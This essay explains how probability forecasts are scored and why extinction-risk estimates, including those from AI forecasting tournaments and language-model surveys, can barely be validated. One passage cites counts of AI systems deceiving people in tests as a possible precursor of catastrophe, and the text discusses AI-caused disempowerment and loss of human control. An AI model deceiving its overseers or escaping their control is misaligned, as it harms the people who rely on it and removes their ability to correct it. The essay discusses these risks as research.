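Suppose one model gives a government a 90% chance of surviving the winter, another gives it 70%, and it survives. The 90% forecast gets the better score, but the evidence in its favour is slight. We can measure it with the likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened:

0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.29

Someone who began with no preference between the models should now think there is about a 56% chance that the 90% model is better. If the government falls, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 in favour of the 70% model, which is stronger evidence but still far from decisive.

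The ratios multiply across independent events, so we can work out roughly how many events it takes to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster. The table assumes that the better forecaster's probability is exactly right every time. The last column applies the result to U.S. presidential elections, which come every four years.

| Better forecaster says | Other forecaster says | Events needed | Years of presidential elections |
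|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8 | about 33 |
| 90% | 70% | 26 | about 100 |
| 70% | 60% | 139 | about 550 |

The political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood likewise argued in 2024 that it may take decades to judge whether real election forecasts are reliable. Even telling a perfect forecaster from someone tossing a coin, as in the top row, takes three decades, and professional forecasters usually differ by much less. No forecasting method stays the same for a century, so in practice nobody will complete the comparison in the bottom two rows from presidential results alone.

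### The reference class problem

Because one outcome can't validate a probability, a reader might check the forecast against past events instead. Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of similar past cases (the reference class). But every event belongs to many such classes, and each can give a different frequency.

To estimate how likely Pakistan was in 1988 to declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years, we can use the outcomes in Tetlock's study to calculate how often countries in several reference classes did so.

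| Class that includes Pakistan | Declared within 25 years | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Countries the study names as having active weapons programmes | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| All candidates on the 1988 list | 3 of 21 | 14% |
| All countries in the world | 3 of about 200 | 1.5% |

All three frequencies are correct. Most people would reject the last one, because we can learn little about Pakistan from Iceland and Fiji. But the class that most closely resembles Pakistan has only five members, so one more or one fewer declaration would have moved the figure by 20 points. A class narrow enough to fit perfectly would contain only Pakistan, leaving no frequency to calculate. There is no formula for how narrow the class should be, so two forecasters can agree on every historical fact and still give very different probabilities. A forecaster in 1988 had an even harder task, without these outcomes to count.

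A language model also chooses a reference class whenever it gives a base rate, often without mentioning it. The reader can ask which cases the model counted, then ask for the frequency in two or three other reasonable classes. The choice hardly matters if the frequencies all fall between 10% and 15%, but if they range from 1.5% to 40%, the model's number mostly reflects which class it picked, and the reader should ask why it picked that one.

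### When it is fair to pool single events

We can still judge a forecaster, though not each individual forecast, by scoring many unrelated forecasts together. A forecaster might give 70% to a coalition collapsing, a court striking down a law and a storm reaching Florida. After several hundred such forecasts, we can check the forecaster's calibration, such as whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. AI makes this much easier because a model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and look up the answers a few months later. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on those questions, compared with 0.179 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (lower is better). A human check of 100 questions suggested that the agents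 resolved about 5% wrongly, which is tolerable for comparing models whose scores differ this much.

Pooling can still mislead, because forecasters who choose their own questions can choose easy ones. Muehlhauser warns against comparing people who forecast different things. A weather forecaster may be no more skilled than someone who predicts revolutions and still have a better Brier score. Forecasters who are being compared should answer the same questions, and the comparison should include all their answers.

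The events also have to be reasonably independent. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could exploit a set of questions about American politics that all depend on who wins the next election. Suppose the race is even and the winner determines the answer to every question. An honest forecaster gives 50% on each question and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with 95% confidence, which gives a score of 0.0025 if the guess is right and 0.90 if it is wrong. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at about 0.45, but half the time the gambler beats the honest forecaster by a wide margin. If twenty gamblers enter a contest, some of them will almost certainly finish at the top. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts have the best expected score but not necessarily the best chance of winning. The formula for repeated runs of a model applies here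 too: fifty questions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 provide only about as much information as three independent ones.

The pooled questions must resemble the new one, and this is the hardest condition to meet. It is the reference class problem again, with the forecaster's past questions as the class. A minister deciding whether to believe a model's 20% chance that a foreign government will fall this year could look at the model's record on all political questions, on questions about governments, or only on those about governments in that region. Each record might show a different level of skill. The narrowest one fits best but contains the fewest forecasts.

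Suppose the minister finds 100 independent cases in which the same version of the model, with the same search tools, gave a government a 20% chance of falling within a year. If the model is well calibrated, between 12 and 28 of those governments will usually have fallen. If 45 had fallen, the minister would have good reason to ignore the model's 20% estimate. If 22 had fallen, it would be reasonable to plan on something near 20%, though the count couldn't show whether the true rate for such cases was 18% or 25%. The minister could not make this kind of count for forecasts about 2050.

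## Why probabilities of extreme catastrophe can never be scored

Suppose a language model forecasts a 5% chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If humanity survives, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.05² = 0.0025, while a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score of 0, however great the danger was. Scoring can therefore only favor lower forecasts, even when they understate the danger.

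Most disasters would leave people who could score the forecasts. *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people, who could look up the old forecasts and score them. But they could score them against only that one pandemic, because they would prepare for the next, and a forecast of that one would be about a different world. When a model gives a probability of "catastrophe", it helps to know whether the word refers to extinction or to a disaster that humanity would survive.

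### What survival shows

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and humanity survives. The likelihood ratio in favour of the first forecaster is

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

Someone who began with no preference between them should now be about 52% confident that the first is better. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 independent periods of survival, which is 3,200 years if each forecast covers a century. People can learn far more from a disaster they live through. If the two forecasters had given those probabilities for a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and it happened, the ratio would be 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 in favour of the second.

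Very long survival is better evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, then

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century.

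This limit covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Surviving that long rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 2.8%, by the same standard that gives 1 in 87,000 a year for natural risks. A yearly risk of 2.8% would make extinction within a century almost certain, so our survival since 1945 is compatible with nearly every estimate of the danger that anyone might defend. Our survival also provides no evidence about the risk from technologies that don't exist yet.

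### The anthropic shadow

Even the evidence on natural risks may be skewed. Geologists estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt partly by counting past eruptions, but people can only find traces of disasters that left survivors to look for them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that such counts therefore understate the danger.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 would have no eruption in that time, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets (9%) would then have an eruption in their past, but the true chance of an eruption is 50%, or 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however dangerous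 its volcanoes were. The researchers conclude that history should give us no confidence about disasters that nobody could survive.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. People who don't know how often volcanoes erupt can learn something from being alive, because survival is more likely where eruptions are rare. This effect exactly cancels the bias. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, with survivors at the end, is

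[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The last factor is the only one that involves survival, and it doesn't contain p, so it cancels when we compare possible values of p. Suppose the record shows one eruption in 11 periods, and q is 10%. If p is 1/2, the chance of getting that record is about 0.05%. If p is 1/11, it is about 3.9%, or 72 times as high. Without the survival factor, both chances would be ten times as high, but the ratio would still be 72. The survivors should conclude that p is near the 1 in 11 they observe.

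Thomas has the better argument, though it depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute. In practice the dispute may not change much. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who took the shadow seriously, tested several ways it could have distorted their limits. In the simplest case, the limits moved by less than a factor of two. The limits were badly wrong only if intelligent observers need an almost fixed time to evolve, which is implausible. The shadow hardly matters for new technologies, because they have no long record to correct.

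### Whether a good record elsewhere would help

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that good scores on other questions are not a reason to trust a forecaster about extinction either, partly because overestimating the probability of rare events barely worsens those scores.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never states a probability below ε = 1%. G therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, which is 10,000 times too high. They ask how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F's average score is better.

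G makes errors only on questions whose true probability p is below ε, which is 1% of them. On such a question, G's expected log score is worse than F's by approximately

p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Adding this up over all values of p from 0 to ε gives an average gap of ε²/4 per question, or 0.000025. With the Brier score, the gap on one question is (ε − p)² and the average is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003.

These gaps are tiny beside the luck in the scores. A single score has a variance of 0.25 under the log rule and 0.039 under the Brier rule. Because F and G answer different questions, their luck is independent and the two variances add up. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected gap must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the averages. This gives

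N = 1.645² × (variance of the difference on one question) / (average gap)²

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants and get 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score. Including the constants raises these to about two billion and two trillion.

The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, they give identical forecasts 99% of the time and get identical scores, so most of the luck cancels. Under the log rule, the variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to about ε²/4, and the formula becomes

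N = 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

| Set-up | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, constants left out | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

The last row is somewhat too low, because the formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve. Only about five of the events that G overrates will happen in 108,000 questions, and with so few the curve is lopsided. An exact calculation for the log score gives about 137,000 questions.

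Even that is more than an evaluator needs. F and G differ only where G's forecast is 1%, so the evaluator can keep just those questions, about 1,400 of them. Roughly seven of the events should happen, whereas G's forecasts imply 14. The events would have to be independent for this comparison to work, but AI systems can easily answer 1,400 questions, and Bosse and colleagues' agents wrote and resolved about that many. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong for a floor of 1%.

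The argument that these probabilities can't be scored is stronger for smaller probabilities. To detect that a forecaster never gives a probability below one in a million, an evaluator would need about 14 million questions on events at least that rare. An AI could answer them all, but somebody would have to find that many independent events and establish whether each one happened.

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves a more general limit. Suppose a model forecasts the death toll of next year's worst epidemic by giving a probability for every possible number. We could blend in, with a weight of one in a billion, an alternative forecast that makes enormous tolls far more likely. The alternative has so little weight that the expected score hardly changes. But the original forecast gives the most extreme tolls almost no probability, so the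 alternative determines nearly all of the probability the blend gives them. Two forecasts can therefore have almost the same expected score under a proper scoring rule and differ enormously about the worst cases.

Adding more questions wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that they would all be about ordinary events. A model might be well calibrated on 1,400 rare events, such as a volcano closing a particular airport or a minor party winning an election. This would be good evidence that it doesn't generally inflate small risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Extinction is at least as different from the events anyone has a record of forecasting as an alien landing is from an election.

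### Judging only the disasters that happened

After a disaster, people often decide whom to trust by asking who predicted it. They rarely collect thousands of forecasts first. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards the wrong people.

Suppose a town has a 5% chance of flooding each year. A careful forecaster says 5% every year and an alarmist says 90%. In flood years, the alarmist's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.90. Over all years, the alarmist averages 0.77 and the careful forecaster 0.05. A newspaper that compares the two only after floods will always rate the alarmist as the better forecaster.

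Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 cases. One forecaster used the available information as well as possible, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the outcome is almost certain given the available information, the best forecaster scores highest even on the extreme cases. Catastrophes are usually hard to predict, so hindsight is most misleading about them.

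The same error occurs outside catastrophes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only when strawberries run out by midday. It will find that the forecasts were too low on those days, even if they were right on average. For public officials, the consequences can be much worse. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A seismologist who has watched such a trial has a reason to issue more warnings, regardless of the evidence.

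Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by choosing cases according to the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they can take every year for which someone predicted a flood with at least 50% probability and count how many of those years had one. Lerch and colleagues also describe scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes but still score the years without them. In their simulation, these rules ranked the best forecaster first again. Both methods require a list of forecasts that includes the false alarms. For an AI system, this means keeping all its warnings, since a developer who publicises one successful warning may have a thousand failed ones that were never publicised.

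### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very small probability has a further weakness. It usually comes from a calculation, and the calculation might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

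One flaw in a thousand arguments may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. Physics has had serious failures too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

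Their other main example is weaker. The safety case for RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, put the risk of making a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that nobody could have observed a universe in which such collisions had destroyed their own planet. This objection is the anthropic shadow again, and if Thomas is right, it did not identify a flaw. But the safety case also had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%, far more than two in a billion.

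*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider even lower, below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be right if the physics is right, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify an overall probability that low.

If a middling estimate is wrong, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher, and the correction hardly matters. But an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall, so allowing for error raises it. An estimate of 99.9999% would move down for the same reason. The formula therefore greatly raises a language model's one-in-a-billion estimate of a danger, but has little effect on an estimate of 10%.

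The formula shows how low an estimate can reasonably go, but it doesn't give a measured risk, because P(X | not A) is itself a guess that nobody can score. To go lower, the forecaster needs a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues credit the later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider with this approach. Its arguments were that black holes would decay, that stable ones would keep an electric charge and so would already have shown up in nature, and that dangerous ones would have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. A reader can ask a language model for a second argument, but two arguments from one model may share a mistake.

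### Asteroids and reactors

Some extreme risks have estimates that most people accept, although nobody has scored a forecast of the catastrophe itself. Asteroid impacts are the main example, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat them as an exception to their argument. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they know how quickly impacts become rarer as the energy rises. If they count 1,000 impacts of a certain energy in a given period, 100 with ten times the energy and 10 with a hundred times, they can expect about one with a thousand times the energy. Later counts can show whether the pattern holds. Scientists also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

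Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any risk model that also predicts smaller, more common disasters. For asteroids, it tests most of the estimate but can't test the last step, from ruined harvests to human extinction.

Nuclear engineers use near misses, which they call precursor events, to check parts of a risk estimate without waiting for a meltdown. Suppose a reactor melts down only if it loses outside power (once in 20 years), its backup generators fail (one time in 100) and the staff can't restore power in time (one time in 10). Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. A fleet of 400 reactors running for 20 years may have no meltdown, but it should have about 400 power losses and, during those losses, about four generator failures. If inspectors find 20 generator failures, the estimate for generator failure was five times too low.

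Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and sometimes they aren't. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. Analysts can use precursors to check the estimate for each failure in a sequence, but precursors may not reveal a single cause of several failures, or a sequence that nobody thought of.

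Researchers can count some possible precursors of an AI catastrophe, such as how often an AI system deceives people in a test, but they don't know how to convert those counts into a probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that no tested model connects such findings to a probability of extinction, whereas epidemiologists could compare their models of COVID with the actual number of deaths. Engineers can use a reactor's wiring diagrams to see which failures lead to a meltdown, but nobody has a comparable diagram for how AI might end humanity. The counts can therefore show that a danger is growing, but not how large it is.

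### Whether an unscored probability is worth stating

Cosmos Institute concludes that a probability is useful only if it can be corrected by observation. If one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at 50% and another puts it at 95%, each can be internally consistent, and no observation will settle which is right.

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, reply that numbers are still better than words. People understand "very unlikely" in widely different ways, and numbers make it easier to see where they disagree. Numbers can also reveal contradictions in one person's beliefs. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down the national grid, and would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand if that happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because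 the route through the cyberattack alone has a probability of 1% × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said only that extinction was "negligible" and would become "a real worry" after such an attack, nobody could have spotted the mistake.

This shows that unscored numbers can help a person reason consistently, but not that the numbers are accurate. The sceptic could fix the contradiction by raising the total to one in 50,000 or by lowering one of the other figures, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either change.

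Defenders of these forecasts also say we can score forecasters on their predictions of events that might lead up to a catastrophe, and trust those who are consistently right. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think forecasts of AI milestones are worth making and scoring. If a forecaster is repeatedly surprised by what AI can do, we have little reason to trust their predictions of what it will do next. But predicting whether AI will reach some ability by 2028 takes a different skill from predicting whether people will keep control of it afterwards.

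The last reply is that governments have to act anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against the launch. Risk managers often have to work with rough judgments from experts, and doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use rough judgments, but it doesn't justify putting them into a cost-benefit calculation as if someone had measured them. When billions of lives are at stake, the result can depend on whether the probability is 1% or 0.01%, and governments can't use scoring to find out which is closer to the truth.

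Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such numbers, and should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and nobody can score that claim either. A robust policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

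## Reading the catastrophe estimates that exist

Many people have published a probability of human extinction, and a language model will give one on request, but nobody can check these estimates against the outcome. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster this century range from about 0.1% to more than 20%. A reader can't tell which is right but can find out how people arrived at each estimate and which parts of it they tested.

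### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 of them as superforecasters and 80 as experts. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the dangers could persuade one another.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that both groups argued together, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and their written reasons came to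 more than five million words.

Hadshar explains that for forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say (reciprocal scoring). The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

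| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts and superforecasters agree only in the last row, where both groups can start from asteroid counts and the geological record, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. For extinction from AI, which has no such record, the experts' probability estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'.

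The 3% figure comes from 29 people who had volunteered for months of debate about existential risks, so it can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously.

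The wording of the question may matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in…") gave estimates about a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That seems right, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

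The numbers are also old. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the median superforecaster didn't expect advanced AI until 2060. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI, rising to 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The higher figures are a better starting point for anyone who now thinks such AI is likely well before 2070.

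### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and ran little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

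Some participants blamed the format. They had to argue in slow comment threads, often with strangers. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Both explanations could be true, but neither helps determine which group was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a wider gap in a follow-up study with 22 people. Participants who were concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Much of this disagreement is about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, Karger says, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

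### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. (The first rule would give human extinction a probability of zero, so its success on ordinary questions is no recommendation here.)

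Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The worst miss was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

Each of the four results alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they all depend on how fast AI improved, so they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts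 may have been more accurate about AI only because they expect faster progress from technology in general.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks. A real correlation could still exist, because 38 questions measure each person's skill poorly, and noisy measurements can hide it. But the scores give no basis for preferring 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists (superforecasters gave this 1%, experts 9%).

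### What 241 language models answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026 for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey. Because the question includes disempowerment, the answers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's extinction figures.

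| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread slightly. Based on Kauk's reliability figures, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 23 for the researchers.

The similarity of the 241 answers is evidence that the models learned from similar material, and a reader who has already seen the expert surveys learns almost nothing more about the risk from it. If every model simply reported the average of what people have written on the subject, all of them would give roughly the same answer, however much the writers disagreed and whatever the truth was. Kauk thinks something like this is plausible, with the developers' later training also shaping the answers. In 18% of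 the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and other explanations may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 241 answers together carry about as much information as two independent opinions.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that models process) to 13.2% at $16, so a ministry's answer can nearly double depending on which model it pays for. Greater capability may not explain the difference. Newer models are more capable at a given price, but after allowing for price, Kauk found no clear tendency for them to give higher estimates. Price may instead reflect how a developer trains its models. Even if capability were the cause, the higher estimates might not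 be more accurate, because a more capable model might just be better at recalling the more pessimistic literature.

Reasoning for longer barely changed the models' best guesses. It mainly raised the top of their 90% ranges, which was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at medium. The wider ranges may well reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but the extra reasoning added no observations, and there is no outcome to check the ranges against.

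Kauk used a single English prompt. The public's answers depended strongly on whether they were given as percentages or odds, so it would be worth asking the models again for odds. Another good test would be to train a model on data without any published estimates and see whether it still gives 10%.

### Building the number from parts

Analysts can also break a danger into parts, estimate each part and combine the results, as nuclear engineers do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, in six steps:

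1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of attacks, such as ransomware.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers without AI, using past cases and expert review.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI could help, in this case two sets of hacking tasks.
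5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI reached a given score.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, to get a range for total yearly damage.

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $25 million a year. If AI raises these four factors by 20%, 50%, 60% and 20% respectively, the total rises to about $86 million. Errors also multiply, so if the estimate of each factor is 1.5 times its true value, the estimated total is about five times the true total.

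Step 5 takes a lot of expert time. Nine cybersecurity experts worked through one scenario using the Delphi method, in which panellists estimate separately, discuss or read a summary of one another's reasons, and estimate again. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate the experts and estimate many more factors.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) examined how well such simulated panels work. They had one language model play five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and take part in the Delphi rounds in each role, with a model as mediator.

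To test panel estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results, in a single round. Panels running GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, while using the mean of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' accuracy fell sharply when the agents and tasks were anonymous, so they were using information about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers. Their stated ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task set and model.

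The quantities that matter in a risk model can't be checked this way, so Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones. On the chance that an attacker with AI help could develop working malware, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by nearly 17. The simulated panels differed more from the humans on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and on the distant future. Both models estimated that ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050 under high warming, while the human experts estimated 120. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

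Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts were more certain than the human experts and often estimated a smaller effect from AI. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware scenario, however, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher counts than the humans for the most capable AI. The direction of the error may therefore depend on the model, in which case no fixed correction will remove it.

One discrepancy came from a badly worded question. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts multiplied the two when they should have started from the payment alone. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasons, reworded the question and got estimates much closer to the human ones. They could not have traced the mistake this way if the experts had given only a number, such as 10%.

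Agreement within a simulated panel deserves little weight, because five roles played by one model are closer to one adviser than to five. Different roles on the same model began 2.4 points apart and ended 0.5 apart after discussion. The same role on different models began 4.8 points apart and ended 4.4 apart. A reader would learn more by running the panel on several models and looking at the first-round answers.

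Even if a panel estimated benchmark scores perfectly, the total would still be unvalidated. Police can count ransomware attacks, but nobody can observe how many there would have been without AI, and nobody knows which scenarios are missing from the list. The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts don't agree on what that is. Estimates for cybercrime are also easier to check because it happens every day, and none of these checks can be applied to estimates of extinction risk.

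### Using numbers that nobody can validate

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep extinction probabilities out of policy, while Bayesians prefer stated numbers to vague words. Karger favours stating the probabilities because officials who debate these risks already assume the risks are large enough to matter. Murray and colleagues published their cyber estimates so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements, but advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

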